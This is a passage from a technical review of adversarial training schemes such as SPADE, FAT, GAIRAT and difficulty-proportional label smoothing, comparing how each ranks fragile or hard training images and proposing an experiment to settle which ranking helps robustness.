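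All of these tests used PGD. On MNIST, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 100 lowered the fixed-budget network's accuracy by another 5.44 points and the ranked network's by 2.28. With steps of 0.01, moving a pixel from one end of the budget to the other takes 80 steps, so 50 were too few. Cheng and colleagues report no AutoAttack results. On every MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack's black-box component was at least as strong as its gradient-based attacks. The MNIST gain is large enough to justify a retest, but until then it is weak evidence.

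The ranking may also go out of date during training. When Cheng and colleagues adversarially trained networks on MNIST, the most fragile digits by average SPADE score changed from 4 and 9 to 1 and 7. On CIFAR-10, automobiles and trucks had the highest scores after adversarial training, whereas Shah and colleagues found that cats or dogs were the weakest class in all 17 of their adversarially trained models. A ranking computed once from a pre-trained network could therefore give the larger budgets to the wrong images.

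### Smaller perturbations for fragile images

Cheng and colleagues' training scheme raises the perturbation budget for most images but skips the attack on those the network currently misclassifies, which gives them a budget of zero. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes friendly adversarial training (FAT), which reduces the perturbation for every fragile image, not just the misclassified ones.

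Instead of the altered image with the highest loss inside the budget, FAT looks for one that the network only just misclassifies:

x̃ = the x′ within ε of x that has the lowest ℓ(f(x′), y),
such that ℓ(f(x′), y) − min over classes c of ℓ(f(x′), c) ≥ ρ.

The constant ρ sets how clearly the network must prefer the wrong class. In practice, FAT runs PGD and stops when the label changes, or a few steps later. If the label of an image changes after κ steps of size α, and the attack stops at once, the perturbation is no larger than

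min(ε, κα)

in L∞. For example, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, an image that falls after one step gets a perturbation of at most 2/255. An image that withstands every step can get the full 8/255.

This budget adapts to each input and shrinks as fragility increases, the reverse of SPADE's rule. According to the paper, FAT gives better accuracy on unattacked images than ordinary adversarial training, with little or no loss of robustness. FAT's score, κ, needs gradients but no extra computation, because the training attack already counts the steps.

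### GAIRAT and other weighting schemes

The same paper introduces geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, which uses κ in the opposite direction. It attacks every image with the full budget but gives fragile images more weight in the loss:

(1/n) Σ ωᵢ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ), with ωᵢ ≥ 0 and an average weight of 1.

Before this scaling, the suggested weight is

w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2,

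where K is the maximum number of PGD steps. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, which gives ordinary adversarial training. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weights are:

| Steps withstood (κ) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before scaling | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

An image that withstands all ten steps gets about 1/22,000 the weight of one the network misclassifies from the start. κ isn't informative until the network has learned something, so GAIRAT can begin with a burn-in period of equal weights. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) treats GAIRAT as a typical example of instance-reweighted adversarial training.

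The argument for GAIRAT starts from the limited capacity of networks. Large networks can fit ordinary training images perfectly, but the researchers found that these networks hardly reached zero error on attacked images within 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Adversarial training has to make the network's output smooth in a whole region around each image, which takes much more capacity than fitting a single point. As training proceeds, more images become "guarded", or hard to attack. The researchers argue that if all images count equally, the guarded ones outweigh the few that could still improve the boundary. They compare the fragile images to the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it.

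"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" reports that GAIRAT makes networks more robust with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy, and that combining it with FAT improves both. But if PGD fails on an image because the gradients are misleading, κ is high and the image gets almost no weight, so training does little to protect it from other attacks. Testing with PGD would miss this weakness because the attack would fail again for the same reason.

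Later results with stronger attacks are discouraging for this kind of method. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) evaluated existing methods with AutoAttack in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* and concluded that those which emphasise fitting hard adversarial images don't achieve true robustness.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results that illustrate the problem with MART, which weights training images by the network's confidence in the true class. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Adaptive auto attack (A³) is a stronger test than plain PGD. It adapts its random starting points and uses statistics to decide which images to stop attacking.

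| Training method | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary adversarial training | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| TRADES | 58.46 | 54.08 |
| MART | 59.05 | 52.19 |

MART looks like the best of the three under PGD, 2.61 points above ordinary adversarial training. Under A³, that lead shrinks to 0.39 points, and MART falls behind TRADES. SPADE's lead over random budgets on CIFAR-10 was 1.84 points under PGD, so a stronger attack could plausibly remove it.

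Other schemes don't need the number of attack steps. Raina and Gales list some that weight attacked images by the gap between classes or by the model's confidence, and one for text classifiers that learns the weights during training.

### Attacking only some of the images

A ranking could also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Most of that computation goes into generating adversarial examples, so a developer might attack only the images most useful to train on. Raina and Gales call this active adversarial training.

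They took a WideResNet trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on adversarial examples made from part of a held-out set of 10,000 images. They chose these images at random, by the entropy of the WideResNet's predictions, or with their detector of attackable images, which had no access to the WideResNet. Then they attacked the test images with PGD, using a budget of 0.03.

Choosing images with the detector gave the most robust network at every fraction tested. Attacking 40% of the images, or about 4,000, was enough for gains that the paper calls competitive. The paper shows the results only as a graph of fooling rates and doesn't report a test with AutoAttack.

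The detector also had an advantage because Raina and Gales had trained it on the results of attacking the same held-back images on three other networks. Any estimate of the savings should subtract the computation those attacks take. The ranking needs gradients from those three networks, though not from the target.

### SALMAN-guided fine-tuning

For language models, *SALMAN* gives more weight to fragile texts and less to robust ones while fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a task. This follows the same proposal, but it isn't adversarial training because it doesn't attack the texts during training. Scoring the texts requires the model's hidden states but not its gradients.

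The researchers added these weights to ROSE, a fine-tuning method that discards parameter updates it classifies as spurious, and applied it to RoBERTa. They tested the model on ordinary texts from the GLUE benchmark and altered ones from AdvGLUE. Both benchmarks include SST-2, which contains film reviews, and QNLI and RTE, which contain pairs of texts.

| Task | GLUE, ROSE alone | GLUE, with SALMAN | AdvGLUE, ROSE alone | AdvGLUE, with SALMAN |
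|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.84 | 94.84 | 37.67 | 41.22 |
| RTE | 78.34 | 78.34 | 35.49 | 40.75 |
| QNLI | 92.19 | 92.81 | 44.19 | 48.02 |

Accuracy on the altered texts rose by 3.6 to 5.3 points without lowering accuracy on the ordinary ones. Each task has only two possible answers, and even the improved models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection, so these figures don't measure how the models would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

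A separate test measured how much BERT's and GPT-2's internal representations changed after edits such as dropping nouns or swapping words. SALMAN-guided fine-tuning improved this measure in 28 of 32 comparisons, left it unchanged in three and worsened it in one. Neither experiment includes a model fine-tuned with the same weights assigned to texts at random. Unequal weights could help for reasons unrelated to the ranking, as random budgets did in SPADE's MNIST experiment.

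### Hard images and robust overfitting

The case for limiting the influence of hard images rests on robust overfitting, in which a network late in adversarial training keeps improving on the attacked training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls. GAIRAT attributes this to the large number of guarded images, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to the hard images.

Liu and colleagues measure an image's difficulty by the loss on its attacked version, averaged over all of training. An image's score, d(x), is the share of training images with a higher average loss, counting ties as half, so it is near 0 for the hardest images and near 1 for the easiest. They found that the choice of network and the length of training hardly affect the score. Computing the score requires gradients because it depends on attacks.

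They then trained a ResNet-18 on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, either the easiest, the hardest or a random set, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training at a budget of 8/255, the network overfitted on the random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, it overfitted more severely and failed to become robust. With ordinary training, the network still learned something useful from the hardest images, and results differed much less between the sets.

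When the model was trained on all the images, the loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Late in training, the loss on harder groups began to fall faster, and the error on attacked test images rose at the same time. This fits the proposed explanation, but the timing alone can't prove it because other things also change late in training.

Liu and colleagues also prove that adversarially training a linear classifier on data it can separate with a margin produces a boundary that depends only on the support vectors, which are the hardest images by their definition. GAIRAT's developers use the influence of support vectors as a reason to give such images more weight. Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite because, under their model of the data, training on harder examples leads to lower robust accuracy on new ones, and the difference grows with the budget.

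Lee and colleagues tested the idea by removing images from the CIFAR-10 training set. They ranked the images by how often the network misclassified the unattacked versions during training, a score that needs only labels. The table shows the effect of removing 10,000 of the 50,000 images, with robust accuracy measured by A³.

| Images removed | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
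| none | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training data made the network more robust. Removing the easiest fifth lowered robustness by 2.09 points, which counts against GAIRAT's assumption that safe images matter little, although some of that loss could come from having less data.

Further tests suggest that the network memorises the hardest images. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them got 0%. The 0% is less surprising because these were the images that a similar network had most often got wrong even without an attack. In a more convincing test, giving these images random labels only lowered robust accuracy from 46.07% to 45.67%, so their correct labels did almost nothing for robustness. Removing the images raised robust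 accuracy to 48.81%.

The theory behind these experiments is weaker. In a two-class linear model, an image at distance d from the boundary influences the weights in proportion to σ(−d) = 1/(1 + eᵈ), and an attack of size ε reduces its distance to d − ε. Lee and colleagues prove that the attack widens the difference in influence between a hard image and an easy one. With d = 1 for the hard image, d = 5 for the easy one and ε = 0.9, the difference grows from 0.26 to 0.46. But the hard image's relative influence shrinks, from 40 times the easy one's to 29 times. A second set of theorems assumes that hard examples contain no robust features and that the network fits them using features that don't carry over to new data, so it is unsurprising that training on them reduces robustness.

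### Softer labels for hard images

Removing images requires a cut-off, and the best one depends on the dataset and the budget. Lee and colleagues found that removing up to about 20% of the images helped on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy declined when they removed more. They therefore propose keeping all the images and softening their labels, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS).

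1. Train the network adversarially for 90 epochs, recording how often it misclassifies each unattacked image.
2. Rescale these counts to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. Call the result s.
3. For the rest of training, give the correct class a target probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s instead of 1, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.

With λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 for its own class. The hardest gets 0.5 for its own class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine, so the network gains less from memorising it.

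The table gives robust accuracy under A³ at a budget of 8/255. "Uniform smoothing" softens every label equally. STL-10 is another benchmark of photographs in ten classes.

| Images | Ordinary adversarial training | Hardest tenth removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| SVHN | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
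| STL-10 | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |

Uniform smoothing is a better control than anything in the SPADE experiment. On CIFAR-10, DPLS and uniform smoothing soften labels by almost the same amount on average, but DPLS is 2.04 points ahead, so it matters which images get the softer labels. Assigning the same mix of hard and soft labels at random would test this more directly.

DPLS also improved TRADES by 1.1 to 2.9 points across the four datasets. It helped stronger methods less, adding 0.55 points both to a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training and to one that uses a million generated images.

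On SVHN too, the measured gain depends on the attack used for testing. Under PGD, DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost 24 points, from 52.88% to 76.53%. Under A³, its robust accuracy was only 42.01%, though this was still 6.81 points above ordinary adversarial training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two attacks resembles gradient masking.

Lee and colleagues also tried a published difficulty score computed from ordinarily trained networks. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 52.9%, about half the gain from using the network's own record of mistakes. A developer can therefore improve adversarial training with a ranking that uses no gradients and no access to the network being trained. But this ranking is based on how hard images are to learn, which isn't the same as fragility, and it helped by reducing the influence of the highest-ranked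 images.

### How both proposals could be right

The two sides mostly rank images by different properties and then change different things.

| Method | Score | Does the score need gradients? | Images with high scores get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE-guided training | distortion between inputs and outputs | no | a larger budget |
| FAT | few PGD steps to change the label | yes | a smaller perturbation |
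| GAIRAT | few PGD steps to change the label | yes | more weight |
| active adversarial training | detector trained on other networks | only from the other networks | attacked first |
| SALMAN-guided fine-tuning | distortion between layers | no, but it needs hidden states | more weight |
| DPLS | mistakes on unattacked images | no | a softer label |

Two training images can both lie close to the decision boundary, and so have a small minimum adversarial perturbation, for different reasons. One might show a dog from an unusual angle, which the network narrowly classifies correctly. The other might show an ordinary dog that someone labelled "cat", and the network has memorised the wrong label. Training harder on the first image moves the boundary away from dogs, but training harder on the second enlarges a region classified as "cat" among the dogs and makes nearby dog images more fragile.

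Liu and colleagues found that the hardest CIFAR-10 images include ambiguous and mislabelled ones. SPADE might rank such images as highly fragile, because a network that has memorised a wrong label gives that image an output far from those of similar-looking images, and SPADE measures this kind of distortion. SPADE doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish between the two dogs.

GAIRAT partly anticipates this, noting that one could discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers and keep large weights for those close to it. Its experiments don't include this step, though, so every misclassified image gets a large weight. If GAIRAT did discard outliers, both proposals would concentrate on images that are fragile but learnable, and they would disagree mainly about the safest images.

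The effect of removing hard images also depends on the perturbation budget. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, removing the hardest tenth of the images raised robust accuracy under A³ by 0.76 points at a budget of 8/255 and 0.68 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.34 at 2/255. With TRADES, removing them helped only at 8/255. At a small budget, a network may still learn something useful from images that it could only memorise at a large one.

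Timing also matters. When Liu and colleagues added training images from easiest to hardest, the extra images helped only if training stopped early. A developer might therefore give hard images full weight at first and reduce that weight before the network starts to memorise them. DPLS does roughly this by softening labels after epoch 90.

### A comparison that could decide

No published experiment changes only the order of the images in a ranking. A test that did so could work as follows.

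1. **Fix the treatment.** Give a budget of 12/255 to a fixed tenth of the training images and 8/255 to the rest. Every network then has the same average budget.
2. **Change only which images get it.** Choose the tenth by each fragility score, by the same score reversed, and at random.
3. **Separate fragile from hard.** In a further group of networks, exclude the images that are hardest to learn before choosing the most fragile tenth.
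4. **Test the skipping rule separately.** Train every version with and without attacks on misclassified images.
5. **Use strong attacks.** Choose when to stop training on separate validation images, then measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack.
6. **Repeat.** Train each version from several random seeds and report the spread.

The proposals predict different results:

| Images with the larger budget | If fragile images need more training | If hard images cause overfitting | If both are right |
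|---|---|---|---|
| most fragile tenth | best | worst | mixed |
| random tenth | middle | middle | middle |
| least fragile tenth | worst | best | below the best |
| fragile but learnable tenth | close to best | better than the most fragile tenth | best |

If all the versions give about the same result, the ranking doesn't matter at this budget. The experiment should then be repeated with larger differences in treatment, and with weights or softened labels in place of budgets, since a ranking that doesn't help with budgets could still help with the others.

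Differences of a point or two are hard to measure. If two networks disagree on 10% of 10,000 attacked test images, the standard error of the difference in their robust accuracy is about 0.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. A few runs of each version would be enough to detect a gain like SPADE's 1.84 points, but a gain of half a point might need many more.

The scores in step 2 should include the confidence margin and GAIRAT's κ, because a developer can get both during training with almost no extra computation. If they work as well as SPADE, there is no reason to build the graphs.
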